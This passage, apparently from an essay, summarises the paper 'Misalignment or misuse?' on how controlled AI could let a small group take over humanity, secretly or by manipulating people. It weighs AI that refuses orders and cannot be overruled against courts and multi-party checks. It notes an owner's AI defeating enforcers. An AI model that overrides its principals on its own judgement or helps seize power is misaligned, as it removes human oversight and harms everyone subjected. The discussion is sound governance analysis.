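*Misalignment or misuse?* warns that a small group with a monopoly on such systems could take control of humanity, perhaps secretly or by manipulating people into accepting them as leaders. Giving more people access might not help, because any of them could try to subjugate the rest. Rival systems might restrain one another, but people without one would still depend on those who had one.

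*Misalignment or misuse?* points out that this danger depends on alignment, because nobody can reliably carry out a plan with a system that won't follow it. Many current methods for making AI do what its users want may therefore make deliberate misuse easier. According to the paper, developers could in principle avoid this tradeoff.

One way to protect everyone else would be to build AI that refuses harmful orders. That would limit its owner, but if nobody could overrule its refusals, people would depend on the AI's judgement instead, and Sparrow's objection would apply again. Another way would be to put checks on the owner, such as courts or a requirement that several independent bodies approve major decisions. *Misalignment or misuse?* stresses good governance along with technical controls. Republicans would add that other people must be able to use these checks against the owner's will,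 so a court order would do little if the owner's AI could defeat anyone who came to enforce it.
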